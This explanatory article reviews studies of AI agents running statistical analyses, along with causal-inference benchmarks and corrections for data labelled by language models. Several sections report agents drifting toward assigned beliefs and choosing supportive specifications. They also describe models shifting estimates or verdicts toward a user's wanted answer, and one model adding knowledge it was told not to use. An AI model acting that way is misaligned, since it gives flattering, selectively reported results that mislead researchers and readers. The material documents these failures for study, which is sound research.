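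On immigration, the human teams and the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Among the 42 human teams with a clear stance, the two camps' estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The gap between the agents' two camps was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap (calculated before rounding). On the other three questions, the agents' findings also followed their assigned beliefs.

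Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points, a gap that can only come from the agents' choices. The main result also held when Codex was the analyst and when the researchers told every agent which outcome and which measure of immigration to use.

### Exploring and selecting

An agent's belief could lead it to explore different specifications, or to explore the same ones and select a result that fits the belief. The researchers had a record of every specification, so they could separate the two effects. They counted the growth of the gap from round 1 to round 10 as exploration, and any further difference between round 10 and the final reports as selection.

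Suppose the average estimates of the two groups differ by 0.1 points in round 1 and by 1.1 in round 10, and their reported estimates differ by 2.0. Exploration then adds 1.0 point to the gap and selection adds 0.9. These figures are invented, but the real gap followed a similar pattern. It was close to zero in round 1 on all four questions, grew as the agents saw more results, and widened again when they chose what to report.

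The agents' notes show how exploration can go wrong without obvious misconduct. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran nearly the same simple regression and got nearly the same small negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded it as consistent evidence of less support. The other agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and planned a model with a separate baseline for each country. This concern was sensible, but it applied equally to the first agent's regression.

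The choice of immigration measure also affected the estimate. Specifications that used the share of residents born abroad were much more likely to give a negative estimate, while those that used recent migration tended to give a positive one. The odds of using recent migration were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

Averaging the results of all 100 specifications instead of picking one would remove the effect of selection, but the average would still depend on which specifications the agent had explored. Choosing the specification before anyone sees a result prevents both problems.

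### What reviewers could see

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and it passed reports from the opposing camps at similar rates. The researchers also asked three people with doctoral-level training in statistics to check a sample of 40 reports for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

These reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as a published paper. They didn't see the other 99 specifications. A reviewer who receives only the third row of the sales example can judge whether leaving out the school's order is reasonable, but can't know that the analyst first tried keeping it.

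The pass rates are less informative about the quality of the analyses. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer agreed with their majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. That sounds respectable, but if the AI passed 86% of the sample and the majority passed 78%, they would agree on about 70% even if they assigned their verdicts at random:

0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70

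The results show that most of these reports look acceptable to a reader, and that reviewing them one at a time doesn't expose the selection. The same results are weak evidence that the AI reviewer can tell a sound analysis from a flawed one.

### The m-value

A p-value takes the specification as given. Miao and colleagues propose a companion measure, the m-value (short for multiverse value), which describes how unusual a result is among the other analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data:

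m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

Here t₀ is the reported result, D is the dataset, A is an analysis drawn at random from a collection Π of acceptable analyses, and T(D, A) is the result of running A on D. The calculation finds the share of analyses with results at or below t₀ and the share with results at or above t₀, then doubles the smaller share.

Suppose an analyst reports that advertising raises sales, with an estimate 2.6 standard errors above zero. This is a z-score of 2.6, and its p-value is 0.009. Agents then run 200 acceptable analyses of the same data, and only four give a z-score of 2.6 or more:

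m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04

The result is significant, but few other analyses would have produced a result as strong. If 90 of the 200 analyses had reached 2.6, m would be 0.90 and the reported result would be typical.

The m-value depends on which analyses the agents run. Suppose another 200 agents get a different prompt and 36 of them reach 2.6. With all 400 analyses included, m becomes 2 × 40/400 = 0.20, though neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. The researchers therefore say that anyone reporting an m-value has to state the agents, beliefs and prompts behind it. The choice of model made little difference in their own test, where 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of an m-value of 0.05 when the researchers replaced Claude's analyses with Codex's.

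A correct analysis can also have a small m-value. In the blood-pressure trial with ten patients, the correct method averages each patient's readings before comparing the groups. If 196 of 200 agents ran the t-test on all 100 readings and four averaged first, the correct result would have an m-value of 0.04. The methodological review is supposed to remove the 196 faulty analyses, so the m-value's reliability depends on how well that review works.

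For the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 specifications that had passed the AI review. The middle 95% had z-scores between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. In effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so one such interval would greatly understate the uncertainty.

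They then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from the 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant human results it was 40%. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It may also mean that the agents explored too narrow a range, since about 20% of the human specifications used model types the agents never tried. The extremely small p-values for this comparison are unreliable because their calculation assumes the 897 specifications are independent, even though they came from only 42 teams.

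Researchers who have run every analysis still have to summarize the results. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes asking Claude Code to reproduce a published study and run many alternative analyses. It warns that nuance may be lost when researchers try to draw a conclusion from them. For the immigration data, "the answer depends on how one measures immigration" is harder to put in a headline than a single average effect, but it is more accurate.

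### Stating a belief and asking for a result

Miao and colleagues' agents drifted towards their beliefs without being told to find support for them. In other experiments, stating a belief had little effect, while asking for supportive results had much more.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI coding tools and an American election survey. The prompt was neutral, expressed doubt about the hypothesis, expressed belief in it, or asked the agent to search for support. Moving from the most sceptical prompt to the one that pushed hardest for support raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the coding trial. Changing the prompt only from doubt to belief made a modest difference.

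An AI auditor with access to each agent's code and output rejected about 22% of analyses under the neutral, sceptical and favourable prompts, and more than half under the two with instructions to search. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. Unlike the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study, this auditor could see attempts that the final report left out, but it still had to decide which searches went too far.

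Alizadeh and colleagues separated the agents' estimates from their verdicts. They repeated the immigration task but added a sentence about the analyst's belief that immigration strongly reduces support for welfare. In another version, they asked the agent to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
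| Stated a belief in the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asked for results that fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

*Runs that concluded that immigration reduces support for welfare, from Alizadeh and colleagues.*

The request barely changed Codex's verdicts but reversed most of Claude Code's. Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the change was in how Claude Code interpreted the estimates. In neutral runs, it often wrote down a rule before it began, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significantly negative. It referred back to such a rule in ten of the 20 neutral reports, compared with two of the 20 reports it wrote after receiving the request.

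One of those runs instead adopted a rule after seeing the results, concluding that the data supported the hypothesis because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the estimates came from the same survey and overlapped heavily, so an accidental pattern in the data could push most of them the same way.

A reader can catch this kind of error by comparing the conclusion with the full set of estimates, if the report includes them. People also draw conclusions that their estimates don't fully determine. Across the 73 human teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

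Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) looked for p-hacking in 640 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex analysed data from four published papers. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, the agents' estimates shifted only modestly under ordinary prompts, including prompts that indicated which direction of result was preferred. Some requests that were more explicit weakened the agents' refusals and led them to inflate their estimates.

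Differences between the experiments might explain why beliefs had more effect on Miao and colleagues' agents. Those agents received a paragraph of opinion that told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and they were reminded of their perspective in every round. They also had to pick one result from 100. Alizadeh and colleagues added a single sentence and averaged over all the analyses the agent ran, so their measure left out any effect of belief on which result the agent would select. They also compared one belief with none, instead of comparing two opposing beliefs. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. In Liu's experiment with investment returns, one encouraging sentence made agents report many more signals, which is another reason not to assume that stating a belief is harmless.

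### Whether better models resist better

A more capable model might resist a user's wishes because it understands the evidence better, but it might also be better at working out what the user wants and finding an analysis that provides it. Allen and Peterson tested these possibilities with simulated prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with another. After the mergers, prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and didn't change in the other three, so the average rise across all six was about 4.2%.

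They gave the data to fourteen models that could run code. The prompt asked each model either to determine the effect of mergers, to show that prices rose, or to show that they didn't. The measure of how far a model gave way was the relative drop in its estimate:

(neutral estimate − estimate when asked to show no rise) / neutral estimate

A model scores 0 if its estimate stays the same when it is asked to show no rise, and 0.75 if its estimate falls from 2% under the neutral prompt to 0.5%. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt generally shifted their estimates most toward the wanted answer. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted none. The pattern was the same when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

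This is good evidence that accuracy under a neutral prompt doesn't protect a model against a leading one. It is weaker evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and resistance to leading prompts. The fourteen models come from only four companies, so they aren't independent cases, and the score becomes unstable when a model's neutral estimate is close to zero. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that two advanced models reacted very differently to the same request. Claude Code gave the wanted verdict in 18 of 20 runs and Codex in five, so the way a company trains its models may matter as much as how capable they are.

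### Worse than people, or only cheaper to rerun

Under neutral prompts, the agents in the immigration study concluded that immigration reduces support for welfare about as often as human teams did. Eight of 72 human teams (11%) reached this unusual conclusion, compared with two of 20 Claude Code runs (10%) and three of 20 Codex runs (15%).

In Miao and colleagues' study, agents did worse than human teams on one measure, the gap between the average z-scores of opposing camps. The gap was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams, so the agents' opposing findings looked far more certain. This may be partly because each agent had 100 results to choose from. The comparison is also uneven because the agents were assigned a belief, reminded of it ten times and made to pick a single result, while the human teams were not.

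The clearest difference between agents and human teams is cost. An agent in that study ran its 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68, while a project with dozens of human teams takes months or years. If each neutral run has a 10% chance of supporting the hypothesis, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one that does, at a cost of about $34. The user can then keep only a supportive report, without ever having asked for a biased analysis or stated a belief, and that report may contain no errors. A person could do the same by commissioning 20 independent analyses, but few people could afford it, and the 19 analysts whose reports were discarded would know what they had found.

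Rerunning an analysis with AI agents is easy, and it can also show how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card project and let them settle the details it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so those details made little difference. The researchers recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. Readers could then see whether the user had asked for a particular answer, but they would also need to know how many times the user ran the prompt.

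## Confounding, causal claims and knowledge the data do not contain

An analyst who publishes every prompt and specification can still be wrong about cause and effect. A causal claim depends on why some people received a treatment and others didn't, and a table that records what happened to them seldom includes the reason.

### The kidney-stone figures

A medical study compared open surgery for kidney stones with a less invasive method. These are the numbers of successful treatments:

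| | Open surgery | Less invasive method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The less invasive method looks better overall, but open surgery did better on both small and large stones. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happened because stone size is a confounder. Doctors used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Large stones made up 75% of the open operations and only 23% of the less invasive ones.

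For a fairer comparison, an analyst can calculate how each treatment would have done with the same mix of stones. Of all 700 cases, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

Open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%

Less invasive method: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

A hypothesis test on the overall figures doesn't prevent the mistake. The difference in favour of the less invasive method has a p-value of 0.13. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the p-value would be below 0.001, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the less invasive method is better.

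### Why the numbers can't settle the question

Suppose the same figures came from a trial that randomly assigned patients to two drugs. Drug A has the figures for open surgery, and drug B has those for the less invasive method. The rows now show whether blood pressure was low or high after treatment, instead of stone size. With drug B, 270 of 350 patients had low blood pressure after treatment, compared with 87 of 350 with drug A.

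Lowering blood pressure may be how drug B works, so comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide much of its benefit. The overall comparison, 83% against 78%, is the right one here. Every number is the same as before, so the analyst cannot work out from the table alone whether to split it.

To estimate a treatment's total effect, an analyst should control for confounders and generally leave out variables that the treatment affects. This requires knowing the order of events and what caused them, and having a record of every important confounder. If doctors had reserved open surgery for healthier patients and nobody had recorded the patients' health, the adjusted 83.3% would be misleading too. Random assignment avoids the problem because chance alone decides who gets which treatment.

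### Early tests of causal reasoning

The Corr2Cause benchmark, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), has more than 200,000 items. Each describes correlations between variables and gives a causal claim, and the model must judge whether the claim follows. If A and B are correlated, for example, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. But suppose B is correlated with both A and C, while A and C are unrelated. Then A and C must both cause B, provided no other variables are involved and no effects cancel out.

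Several early models did poorly on these puzzles. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) improved the results of five models by asking a fixed series of questions. The questions followed the PC algorithm, a classical procedure that removes links between unrelated variables and then works out the direction of the rest. This suggests that the models had more trouble organising the argument than carrying out its steps.

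Models also presented correlations as causal in ordinary writing. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested three models by having them write press headlines about spurious correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely to imply causation. When the prompt included a mistaken belief that the relation was causal, the models were more likely to make this error, especially GPT-4o mini. Headlines are a hard test because they are meant to attract readers, which encourages exaggeration, as the follow-up *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) notes.

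### Estimating effects from data

Newer benchmarks supply a dataset and require an estimate. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions about real datasets from political-science papers and textbooks. For each one, GPT-5.3 had to estimate a causal effect and specify a research design, the argument for why a comparison reveals a cause. One common design compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

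GPT-5.3 named the right kind of design for 81% of questions but got every detail right for only 38%. Some errors were mainly about terminology, such as using the wrong technical name for the effect (28 answers). Others could bias the estimate, such as leaving out necessary control variables (42 answers).

In 24 answers, many of them among those 42, GPT-5.3 treated observational data as if they came from a randomised trial, which needs no control variables. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the question caused this error. All 24 answers concerned data on home visits to young children that originally came from a real randomised trial, so the model may have been drawing on knowledge of that trial.

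The estimates were better than the designs. They fell inside the reference analysis's 95% confidence interval in 83% of cases, and the two analyses gave significant effects in opposite directions in only about 1%.

Code that runs can still estimate the wrong thing. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) examined 426 analyses that ran without error on simulated data. Of these, 15.5% produced either no usable estimate or one more than 50% away from the reference.

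The researchers then had nine models commit to a design before seeing the data. The models got both the estimate and its standard error right on 15.0% of datasets with their own designs and on 51.5% with the reference design. Many failures came from code that didn't run, since the models had one attempt and few software libraries. Where the code ran with both designs, the reference design raised the success rate from 36% to 98.5%. Agreement between models did not guarantee a correct answer. In an earlier trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075, when the correct value was 1.428.

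A classic dataset on job training shows how large the bias from confounding can be. In an American experiment, training raised average earnings in 1978 by $1,794. Researchers often replace the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys, to see whether a statistical method can still recover that figure. Simply comparing average earnings then gives an estimated effect of −$15,205 with one survey and −$8,498 with the other, because the people surveyed were much better off than the trainees.

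In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a disguised version of this task. When the model wrote its own code, its error was often larger than the effect. When it used a fixed workflow of standard adjustments and checks, built by the researchers at Netflix, the median error was 19% for one survey and 52% for the other. For the harder survey, the workflow's review step approved only one of the 20 results, because too few of the people surveyed resembled the trainees.

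### Questions that need an experiment

Sometimes no analysis of the available data can answer a causal question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a subsidy that encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. If the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, it can help researchers estimate the effect of irrigation among the farmers it persuades to irrigate. Estimating the average effect among all farmers requires further assumptions.

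Leban and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on simulated data with known answers. All of them could work out the causal structure from a written description. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be estimated when it couldn't, usually because the description included a variable like the subsidy. Even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred in the right place but too narrow.

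An experiment can settle such a question, if the analyst knows what to try. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a failing system, such as a greenhouse, with about 25 controls, and allowed them at most 15 experiments. The controls had realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses didn't help. GPT-6 Astra, the best of twelve models, found a working fix 53% of the time. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them succeeded 51% of the time. The correlations helped in deciding what to test, although many were misleading about causes. Neither Astra nor the script could reliably repair a system with two independent faults.

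### Recognising a famous dataset

A false pattern can also come from what a model learned in training. *Elephants Never Forget* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on well-known tables and found that they had memorised the opening rows of every one that was public before 2021. They had memorised much more of some, including the Titanic passenger list and the Iris flower measurements. It found no sign that they had memorised new datasets. An earlier paper, also called *Elephants Never Forget*, showed that memorisation can make a model's score on a famous dataset an invalid measure of how well it handles new data.

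If a user uploads the Titanic passenger list and asks who was most likely to survive, a model can answer "women and first-class passengers" without looking at the file. That answer is correct for the original list, but it may be wrong for a copy in which someone has accidentally reversed the survival codes.

The job-training result is famous too, so Chou and colleagues checked whether Claude was repeating $1,794 from memory. They resampled the rows, renamed the columns and shifted the trainees' earnings by known amounts. When the prompt contained the full data, Claude's estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar the earnings were shifted, and they were almost never very close to $1,794. Claude was therefore using the disguised data, but this doesn't show what it would do with a version it recognised.

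### When names and numbers disagree

Column names can have a similar effect on data the model has never seen. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), models had to find 26 scientific equations. Two models found all 26 when the variables had abbreviated names that the prompt explained, but every model did much worse when the variables were called A, B and C. A model that sees "force", "mass" and "acceleration" can recall the equation instead of working it out from the data.

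Names may matter less with more data and a different method. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) reports that hiding names and categories raised the error by an average of only 1.1 percentage points across eight datasets, each with 250 training rows. The error fell on two of them.

The conflict is clearest when the data contradict what the variables' names suggest. Besides swapping names, Ma and colleagues gave five models examples in which two variables had exchanged their usual roles, as if a beam's width affected its bending the way its depth really does. They scored predictions from +1 for following the usual relation to −1 for following the exchanged one. After five such examples, the median score was −0.86 without names and only −0.24 with them. For a formula about soil strength, predictions made with names still followed the usual relation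 after all five examples.

For four of the five models, this behaviour was consistent with Bayesian updating, which combines a prior belief with the evidence. Suppose the odds at the start are 99 to 1 in favour of the usual relation, and each contradictory row is three times as likely under the exchanged one. After five such rows the odds are:

99 / 3⁵ = 0.41

This still gives the usual relation a probability of 29%, but after ten rows that falls below 1%. Relying on prior knowledge is sensible when data are few and the established knowledge is correct. But as Ma and colleagues point out, new scientific observations are often few and may depart from established knowledge, so a model with a strong prior may discount them. In *The CRISTAL Method* (2026), researchers swapped the labels for promising and dangerous business assets, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 40%, no better than chance.

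A model can mix prior knowledge with the data even when told to use the data alone. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked Claude to rank possible cancer drug targets using only the supplied measurements. Hiding the gene names changed 16% of the top-20 choices. The gene KRAS rose from fifth to first when its name was shown. Claude justified the higher rank by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the supplied data.

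Some of the changes in ranking could be ordinary variation between runs, but that can't explain where this justification came from. The information about KRAS was correct and relevant to choosing a drug target, but a reader would take the ranking as independent evidence from the measurements. Names had the most influence when the measurements didn't clearly separate the genes. In a similar test on shares, hiding company names changed 30% to 40% of the top choices.

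### Confident errors learned in training

Training text also contains spurious correlations, which a model can repeat with great confidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. They planted a link between surnames and attributes such as birthplace. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random. If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces, the chance that a person was born in the place linked to their surname is:

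0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901

A model asked about a person it knows nothing about can therefore name a birthplace with high confidence. This undermines methods that detect hallucinations by looking for uncertainty in the model's word probabilities or for patterns in its internal vectors. Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when ρ was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" also became less effective as the link grew stronger, and larger models, with up to a billion parameters, were no less vulnerable.

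Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models by asking them factual questions. They estimated how strongly a model might associate a question with its answer by measuring how often the names in both appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Where the overlap was greater, the models were more confident and repeated the same answer more often, even when it was wrong. For the two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. Wikipedia overlap is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, but the result agrees with the controlled experiment.

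These experiments tested facts about people and things, not patterns in tables, but they suggest a risk for data analysis. A model that has learned to associate education with income may report that relation every time, whatever the file contains. Testing the model on shuffled data could expose this, but rerunning the analysis wouldn't.

### What background knowledge adds

The same knowledge can prevent mistakes. If a table of kidney stone treatments has no column for stone size, nothing in the data shows that it is missing. A model that has learned about kidney surgery can point out that doctors choose treatments partly by stone size, and suggest collecting that data. It can also question a weight of 60 kilograms for a three-year-old, which a range check would miss if the column included adults.

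There is some evidence that models can choose suitable control variables on real problems. In Sawarni and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.3 included every necessary control variable for 76% of the questions and avoided harmful ones for 94%, though some designs need few controls. But *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that misread a fall in sales because it didn't connect the dates with the Chinese Spring Festival. A statistical test could show that sales fell, but not that the holiday was the reason.

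*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that background knowledge was worth about one batch of experimental data on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, and the results varied widely between datasets.

Researchers can treat this knowledge as a hypothesis. In *DMCD* (2026), a language model drafts a causal diagram from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests then check the draft against the data. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) has a model estimate how important each variable is, then uses the data to determine how much to rely on those estimates. Neither method can adjust for a confounder that nobody measured. If the hospital never recorded stone size, a model can flag the comparison as unfair, but it can't recover the missing sizes from the success rates.

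## Testing hypotheses on data that a language model has labelled

A language model can also produce the data for a statistical test. Suppose a researcher has 4,000 social media posts and wants to know whether hate speech is more common in one group of users than in another. Labelling the posts by hand would take weeks, so the researcher gives a model a codebook, the written rules for what counts as hateful, and has it label each post. The labels then go into an ordinary regression or hypothesis test as if they were measurements. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on this practice in social science. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and only a handful mentioned the risk of false conclusions in the later analysis.

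### How labelling errors become a finding

Suppose 20% of the posts in both groups are hateful, so there is no difference to find. The model catches 90% of the hateful posts in each group. It also wrongly labels 5% of the harmless posts in group A as hateful and 10% of those in group B, perhaps because group B uses more slang that looks offensive out of context. The shares it labels as hateful are:

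Group A: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

Group B: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

With 2,000 posts per group, this difference has a p-value of about 0.003, even though 92% of the labels are right. Collecting more posts would only lower the p-value.

Errors made at the same rates in both groups wouldn't create a difference between them, but they would shrink a real one. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, and in both groups the model missed 10% of harmful posts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the labelled rates would be 22% and 30.5%, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise distinguishes random errors, which weaken associations, from systematic errors, which push them in a particular direction.

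The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug increased the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 93.6% accurate but missed more side effects among treated patients than among untreated patients gave 0.37. Labels that were 93.8% accurate but missed more among untreated patients gave 1.43. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

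Yang and Wang also had eight openly downloadable models relabel the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of a reading programme in American primary schools. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores for the pupils' essays and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that result.

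### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran each test with human labels and with each model's labels, and treated the result from the human labels as correct.

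| Source of labels | Found a difference when there was none | Missed a real difference | Found a significant difference in the wrong direction | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

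*Error rates from Baumann and colleagues. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.*

Tests on larger models' labels missed fewer real differences, but they found false ones about as often as tests on the smallest model's labels did. Even when a result was significant and in the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

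The risk was highest for borderline results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a significant result in close to 70% of cases. This figure overstates the models' faults, because labels from a second team of careful people could also change a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04. The risk fell as the real differences grew, but remained substantial even for p-values far from 0.05. Baumann and colleagues also changed human labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a model's. For several models and tasks, these random errors led to fewer wrong conclusions than the model's errors did, which suggests that the model's errors were related to the groups being compared.

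The accuracy of the labels was a poor guide to whether a conclusion would hold. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The wording of the prompt made little difference on average. Accuracy, task, model, prompt and closeness to the cut-off together explained only about 15% of the variation in errors, so a researcher can't easily tell which findings to distrust.

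Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. This resembles p-hacking by choice of specification, but the manipulation happens while the data are being created, so the final regression can look ordinary.

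The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o, from 2024, and nobody has repeated the whole experiment with current models. Newer models still make many labelling errors. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models on 18 tasks and measured performance by F1 score, averaged over the categories. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.92 on figurative language and 0.82 on misinformation, but only 0.56 on types of implicit hate speech. It scored 0.30 on judging empathy in conversations, a task on which all 19 models did worse than random guessing, which scores 0.33.

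### Correcting the estimate with hand-coded texts

The remedy is to have people code a random sample of the texts, measure how far the model's labels are off, and adjust the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first part is the average machine label, f, over N texts that only the model has labelled. The second is the average difference between the human label, Y, and the machine label over the n hand-coded texts.

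For example, suppose a researcher draws 500 posts at random from 10,500 for people to code. The model labels 30% of the other 10,000 as hateful. Among the 500, it labels 31% as hateful and people label 25%. The corrected estimate is:

30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The standard error combines the uncertainty in both parts:

√(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Suppose the model and the people disagree on 50 of the 500 posts, 40 that only the model labels hateful and 10 that only the people do. The variance of the disagreement is then 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the standard error is √(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 1.5 percentage points.

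| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human labels alone | 25% | 21.2% to 28.8% |
| Human and machine labels, corrected | 24% | 21.1% to 26.9% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest because it ignores the labelling errors. The corrected interval is about as precise as an estimate from 880 hand-coded posts, so the machine labels save the work of hand-coding another 380.

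If the model were worse and disagreed with people on 100 of the 500 posts, the corrected interval would be slightly wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes a later version of the correction that avoids this by giving poor machine labels less weight.

To compare groups, the researcher has to measure the errors in each group separately. In the example of groups A and B, the average correction would be −2 points for A and −6 for B, which brings both to the true 20%. Subtracting the overall average of 4 points from both groups would leave the false difference unchanged. The correction also makes the estimated difference less precise. With another 250 hand-coded posts from each group, its standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the uncorrected labels. A true difference would have to be about 8 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

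### Regression and the conditions for the correction

For a regression with several variables, Egami and colleagues propose design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's label with a corrected value:

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the machine label and other information about the text. R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for hand-coding. If people code 500 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.05. A post with a g of 0.8 that a person codes as harmless (0) then has a corrected value of 0.8 + (1/0.05) × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. That value is meaningless as a label, but it offsets errors in similar posts that nobody checked, and the corrected values are right on average. The researcher then uses them as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

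The method works even if the machine labels are badly biased, but only if the researcher knows each text's probability of being selected for coding and none of those probabilities is zero. A researcher can deliberately select more of the difficult texts, as long as the formula uses their higher probabilities. Coding the first 500 posts in the file doesn't meet the condition, because the remaining posts had no chance of being selected.

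Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method also requires that the hand-coded texts come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody used them to develop the model. Someone who rewrites the prompt until the model's labels agree with those 500 human labels will underestimate the model's errors on the other texts. For the same reason, Egami and colleagues train their prediction g on some of the hand-coded texts and apply it to others. The free software packages ppi_py and dsl carry out the two kinds of correction.

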